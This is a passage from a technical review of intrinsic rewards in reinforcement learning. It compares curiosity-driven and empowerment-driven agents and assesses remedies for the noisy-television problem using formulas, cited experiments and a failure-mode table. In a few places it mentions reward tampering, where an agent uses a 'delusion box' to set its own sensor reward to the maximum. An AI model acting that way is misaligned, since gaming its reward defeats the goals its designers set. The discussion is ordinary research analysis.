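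Catenacci Volpi and Polani suggest that an agent that stops early keeps itself ready for a different goal, so stopping isn't always a mistake. In an 18 × 18 grid, they moved the goal randomly after 5 to 8 steps and averaged the results over 10,000 runs. From then on, agents that had taken a longer, more empowered route did no worse than agents that had headed straight for the first goal, and possibly slightly better.

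The method still relies on expected returns calculated in advance, and in a world with a hunter, those calculations would have to account for what the hunter will do. The agent must also be unable to tamper with the reward. Catenacci Volpi and Polani ensure this by defining the reward on states that the agent observes fully. If the reward instead arrived through a sensor, a delusion box could set it to the maximum, and the agent would have the same reason to use the box as Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent.

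## Do the remedies for the noisy television also repair empowerment?

Researchers have worked on the noisy television for much longer than on the failures of empowerment, so some of their remedies might be worth borrowing. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, prove a formula that shows what a remedy has to do. For a learner that updates its beliefs perfectly,

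expected surprise = information gain + entropy of the noise

Information gain is how much the next observation reveals about the environment's unknown rules, and only this term shrinks as the agent learns. Each remedy is meant to stop the noise from earning reward.

Empowerment already subtracts noise through the term H(S′|A), so the remedies can help only where a calculation misestimates the noise or attributes it to the agent.

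### Features that keep only what the agent can affect

Inverse-dynamics features, which Burda and colleagues tested in their maze, are the oldest of these remedies in wide use. Oh, Kim and Kim (2024), in *A Temporally Correlated Latent Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, set out the formulas. A network φ compresses each observation, and a second network g guesses the action from two compressed observations in a row. A third network, h, predicts the next compressed observation, and its error is the reward:

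guessed action = g(φ(s), φ(s′))

r = ‖h(φ(s), a) − φ(s′)‖²

The features φ are trained only on the guessing task, so they can leave out static that is independent of the agent's actions, but not static triggered by an action such as pressing the channel button.

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* measures the effect of this weakness in a task where a car drives in a valley. The researchers divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and counted how many the agent visited. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra control that froze the car and replaced its observation with random numbers. With inverse-dynamics features, the share of bins visited fell from 90.9% to 12.8%, the largest drop among the seven methods tested.

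The network g has almost the same function as the guessing network in a variational bound on empowerment, so empowerment already contains much of this remedy. Compressing outcomes could still help when an agent estimates its control from samples. In the earlier example with 16 action sequences and 16 random outcomes, running each sequence ten times gave an estimate of about 1.1 bits, though the true value was 0. Features that merged the outcomes into two groups would reduce the error to about 0.07 bits (own calculation).

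The features can also leave out things the agent really controls. When an agent pushes a box, its own change of position is enough to identify the action, so φ can omit the box. The agent's empowerment near the box would then be no higher than elsewhere, as if it couldn't sense the box. But the features would keep a delusion box's display, because the display depends entirely on the agent's actions.

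### Subtracting the noise

Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, let the agent predict its own unavoidable error. One network has two outputs, the expected next observation ŝ and a variance σ̂² that says how far the real observation will typically be from it. The reward, averaged over the D values in an observation, is

r = (1/D) Σ [ (s′ − ŝ)² − ησ̂² ]

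where η sets how strongly the estimated noise counts. Suppose a sensor value is pure static with a variance of 4, and the agent already predicts its average correctly. Ordinary curiosity pays 4 per step forever. With η = 1 and a correct variance estimate, the average reward is 0. If the estimate is 3, the agent still earns 1 per step, and this remainder doesn't fade. For Super Mario and Space Invaders the researchers set η = 2, which would give −4 for the same static and drive the agent away from it (own calculations).

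Tests of the method used grid worlds with four and six rooms, where an otherwise useless action replaced about half of the next observation with random numbers. This noise greatly reduced the number of states that an ordinary curious agent visited but had almost no effect on the agent that subtracted its estimate of the noise. Without the noise, the two agents explored about equally well.

In the valley test of *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, however, the same method's coverage fell from 33.0% to 13.2%. It was already the weakest of the seven methods without noise, so noise can't fully explain its poor coverage. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not separate noise from ignorance cleanly, and that its variance estimates can be unreliable in unfamiliar places, where a curious agent spends much of its time.

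A learned variance could help empowerment more than any of the other remedies, because it can correct a wrong noise model. If Latent-GCE, the method of Zhao and colleagues, had a separate variance for each state, it could distinguish a windy state from a calm one.

Separating noise from ignorance also keeps an agent from underestimating its empowerment. Suppose the agent's actions have a power of 3 and the real noise has a variance of 1, so true empowerment is 1 bit. If the model is still poor and its own errors add a variance of 8, an agent that treats the total variance of 9 as noise calculates only 0.21 bits (own calculation). It would then avoid a place it could have learned to control.

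Subtracting the entropy of the noise can also repair scores that reward the entropy of outcomes, because the difference is the quantity that open-loop empowerment maximises.

Process empowerment is harder to correct because the calculation should subtract only the randomness that remains in the outcome after the agent has reacted. For the coin that lands and stays on the table, subtracting 1 bit gives the right answer of 0. On the path with one gate, the random light also carries 1 bit, but the agent cancels it by pressing the matching button. Subtracting that bit from the agent's choice between two goals would leave 0 bits instead of the correct 1 (own calculation).

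### Explaining the noise in hindsight

*Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2023) avoids estimating the noise level. In its example, someone bets that a die will land on six and loses. Nobody could have predicted the loss, but anyone who knows the rules can work out afterwards that the bet lost because the die showed another number. A player who still finds the result puzzling has something to learn about the rules.

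Their agent does this with a hidden code z, which a network produces after seeing what happened. Another network tries to reconstruct the new state x′ from the old state x, the action a and the code. The reward for the state and action is the average of

(1/λ) ‖x′ − f(x, a, z)‖² + log [ p(z | x, a) / p(z) ]

The squared error is large if the agent couldn't explain the outcome even with hindsight. The logarithm penalises the networks for putting anything into z that depends on the old state or the action. Without this penalty, z could be a copy of the outcome, so the error would always be zero and the agent would never be curious.

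For the random button with 16 channels, z can record which channel the television drew. The draw fully explains the new picture and doesn't depend on the agent's action, so the reward is 0 instead of 4 bits. For the dial, copying the picture into z would reveal which channel the agent chose. If the agent chose all 16 equally often, the penalty would average 4 bits (own calculations). The networks can therefore lower the reward only by learning how the dial works.

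Jarrett and colleagues added this idea to BYOL-Explore, a curiosity-driven agent that had performed very well in difficult video games. They tested both versions in a maze with four trackers that record how far the agent gets. Each condition had three runs.

| Condition | BYOL-Explore | With hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | Reached all four trackers | Reached all four |
| Obstacles that move at random | Rarely got past the first two | Explored the whole maze |
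| Random pixels whenever the agent does nothing | Did nothing, endlessly | Explored as well as without noise |

The researchers also report better scores in the video game Bank Heist, but these are weaker evidence than the trackers because score is a doubtful measure of exploration in that game. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that the game contains a natural noisy television, because the banks move to random places whenever the player leaves a maze and returns. Their curious agent went in and out repeatedly, and its score rose while it explored less of the maze.

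The method is proven to work only under ideal conditions. If λ is small enough, the reward is at least as large as the gap between the world and the agent's model, and with perfect networks the reward falls to zero. In practice, the agent's estimate of the penalty tends to be too low. Some learnable information could then leak into z, and the agent would stop exploring too early.

Hindsight is risky for empowerment because the agent doesn't have it when it chooses an action. Suppose a lamp lights only if the position of a switch matches a hidden coin. If the coin is known, the switch position determines whether the lamp lights, and the mutual information between them is 1 bit. But an agent that can't see the coin has 0 bits of control (own calculation). A calculation that treated z as known would therefore include control that the agent could have only by seeing the noise in advance.

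The code might still help simulate what an agent could do by reacting to chance events as they happen. That requires predicting the outcomes of actions the agent didn't take, and Jarrett and colleagues point out that their model doesn't guarantee correct predictions for these.

### Rewarding progress

Another remedy is to reward the agent for improving its predictions instead of for getting them wrong. Learning Progress Monitoring, the method in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, updates its prediction model at intervals. A second network learns how large the previous model's errors were for each observation and action. With "error" standing for the logarithm of the mean squared prediction error, the reward is

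r = expected error of the previous model − error of the current model

An update doesn't change the error on static, so static earns no reward on average. If the error on a learnable transition falls from 4 to 1, the reward is ln(4/1) ≈ 1.39. Static in the same picture can shrink this reward. If it adds 4 to the error both before and after the update, the error falls from 8 to 5 and the reward is ln(8/5) ≈ 0.47 (own calculations).

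In a test with handwritten digits, the progress-driven reward for both predictable and random transitions fell to zero after about 150 training steps. The noise-subtracting method took about 400 and favoured the random transitions for part of that time. In a three-room maze with 2,176 states, the progress-driven agent visited 1,434 when a wall showed static and 1,340 when choosing to do nothing displayed a random photograph, more than any competitor in either case. Without noise it visited about 1,269 (own calculation from the reported average over all conditions), slightly fewer than the best competitor's 1,276. In the valley, its coverage fell only from 76.5% to 67.0%. The people who proposed the progress-driven method ran all these comparisons.

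Their theorem shows only that the reward is at least a fixed fraction of the information gain and that both reach zero together. This is weaker than their description of the reward as a "monotone indicator" of information gain, which would mean that more information always earns more reward. Under the theorem, a place with less to learn could still earn more reward.

Elmoznino and colleagues found a different problem when they measured progress by how much an observation improves later predictions. The agent is also rewarded for observations that help predict the next one but reveal nothing about the rules. For example, if a tossed coin stays on the table, seeing how it landed makes the next observation predictable, so the agent gets a reward of 1 bit per toss even if it knows everything about coins (own calculation). Process empowerment counts the same bit as the agent's control.

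Rewarding learning progress could lead an agent to correct a false option such as the painted door, because trying the door would produce a large error that the next update would reduce. But the agent has to try the door first, and a network trained on past errors has no record of an action the agent has never taken.

The reward for learning progress also disappears once the agent has learned everything it can, but empowerment doesn't. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that empowerment is a property of the state, the dynamics and the available actions, so it doesn't depend on what the agent usually does. If empowerment faded too, an agent would have no lasting reason to avoid a death state.

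None of the four remedies lets a fixed script react to a gust of wind or extends the horizon.

### Combining curiosity and empowerment

*Exploration via Empowerment Gain* (Becker-Ehmck, Karl and colleagues, 2021) combines curiosity, which favors exploring, with empowerment, which favors staying where actions have an effect. It rewards the agent for improving its estimate of its own empowerment, which applies learning progress to control instead of prediction. In the paper's grid worlds, the agent was still driven to explore the whole environment, but it concentrated on areas where it seemed to have more influence and avoided very random areas and traps.

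In principle, this drive handles the painted door better than ordinary empowerment does. Discovering that the door is fake lowers the agent's estimate of its empowerment but makes the estimate more accurate, so a drive that rewards accuracy would reward the discovery.

Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, tested a simpler combination of information gain and empowerment in a noisy grid world. The grid had walls, deadly lava and slippery ice on which the agent couldn't control where it ended up. They rewarded agents for information gain, one-step empowerment, or the sum or product of the two. They ran each agent five times, for 10,000 steps each time.

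The information-gain agent discovered the most states, but it kept trying to predict the ice and often slid into the lava. The empowerment agent never died, because it never left its starting state. The agent that followed the sum of the two rewards explored most of the world and avoided the ice once it had recognised that the ice was uncontrollable, so it discovered more states per death than the information-gain agent.

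The empowerment agent had little chance of doing better in this test. It could only move forward, turn left or turn right, so its one-step empowerment was at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, whether it was in a corner or an open hall. Its model also initially predicted the same outcomes for every action, so untried states had zero empowerment (own calculations). A longer horizon might have given the agent a reason to move to a more open area.

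Mantiuk and colleagues then repeated the test with Dreamer, an agent that learns its own model from images, and found a smaller benefit from combining the rewards. In worlds without randomness, information gain worked well, but empowerment kept the agent in a "comfort zone". In random worlds, empowerment worked better, while the information-gain agent fixated on walls that moved at random. The combined rewards generally did at least as well as either reward alone when the agents later had to reach goals in new layouts.

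The researchers note that, in theory, an agent rewarded for information gain shouldn't be attracted to noise. Their result probably comes from how they measured information gain for Dreamer, which was to compare the model's belief about the current situation before and after it received the new image. A television with 16 equally likely pictures changes that belief by 4 bits at every step, even if the model has already learned exactly how the television works (own calculation). This is the same as the surprise reward, so the test shows less about information gain than its name suggests.

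The choice between adding and multiplying the rewards matters most after the agent has finished learning. The sum is then just empowerment, with the same short horizon and the same attraction to a delusion box. The product falls to zero everywhere, so the agent would eventually lose interest in the delusion box, but it would also stop preferring a safe room to a death state.

Another approach uses curiosity first and empowerment later. *An Empowerment-based Solution to Robotic Manipulation Tasks with Sparse Rewards* (2020) does this with simulated robots that lift and move objects. A reward for novelty early in training gives the networks enough experience to estimate empowerment reasonably well. The resulting agents outperformed those trained with other exploration methods, but the tasks tested learning from rare rewards, not coping with distracting noise.

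People show a similar sequence. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025) reports that players' information gain fell as they ran out of easy things to observe, while their empowerment rose steadily. Players with higher empowerment also tended to explore more successfully. This correlation doesn't show that people seek empowerment, because good players would gain more control anyway.

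### Which failures would a perfect model cure?

The table compares the noisy television with the failures of empowerment. "More data" means more experience of the environment or more simulated runs, with the same drive and horizon.

| Failure | What the agent misjudges | Effect on the agent | Does more data cure it? | Available remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy television (prediction-error curiosity) | Randomness looks like something to learn | Draws it in | No | Noise subtraction, hindsight, learning progress |
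| Fixed action sequences | Control that depends on reacting | Keeps it away from noisy routes | No | Closed-loop probing |
| Credited noise | Lasting chance events look like control | Draws it in | No | Policies drawn beforehand, directed information |
| Too few samples | Chance differences look like effects of actions | Draws it in | Yes | More runs, tests on fresh samples |
| Short horizon | Later losses don't count | Gives no warning until too late | No | Longer horizon, summed future empowerment, a task |
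| Wrong model | False options or wrong noise levels | Draws it in or keeps it away | Yes, if the agent tests the errors | Noise estimates for each state, exploration, carrying out options |
| Local maximum | Nothing, but the way to a better place scores lower | Keeps it where it is | No | Summed future empowerment, a task |
| Delusion box or useless control | All control counts as equally valuable | Draws it in | No | Carefully chosen outcomes, a task |

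A perfect model doesn't fix naive curiosity about true randomness, because the random television stays just as rewarding. For empowerment, a perfect model solves the problems of the painted door, the understated noise and the unfair penalty on unfamiliar places. It doesn't help an agent whose calculation leaves out its ability to react, stops before the poison takes effect or ranks a lamp panel above food. These errors come from what the formula counts, which a better model doesn't change.

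Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, give an example in which curiosity and empowerment both lead an agent to make the wrong choice about a machine whose rules it knows from the beginning. The machine has an alarm that will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. At the start, the agent can inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but permanently switches off a display. If the agent plays instead, the display stays on and shows a digit that the agent selects and a random colour.

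Each time the display responds, the random colour gives a curious agent 1 bit of surprise (own calculation), and the choice of digit gives the agent 1 bit of empowerment. Both drives therefore reward playing. If the agent inspects the machine with probability s, its long-run average empowerment is (1 − s)/2 bits per step, which is highest when it never inspects. Waiting can't replace the inspection, because after any period of silence the alarm could still ring later or never ring.

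Viteri and colleagues prove that rewarding an agent for the total information it gains about its environment, without discounting later gains, rewards every strict improvement in exploration. The proof assumes that there are finitely many possible environments and that the agent considers each of them possible. This reward solves the problem of exploration, but it gives the agent no reason to keep control once it has learned about its environment.
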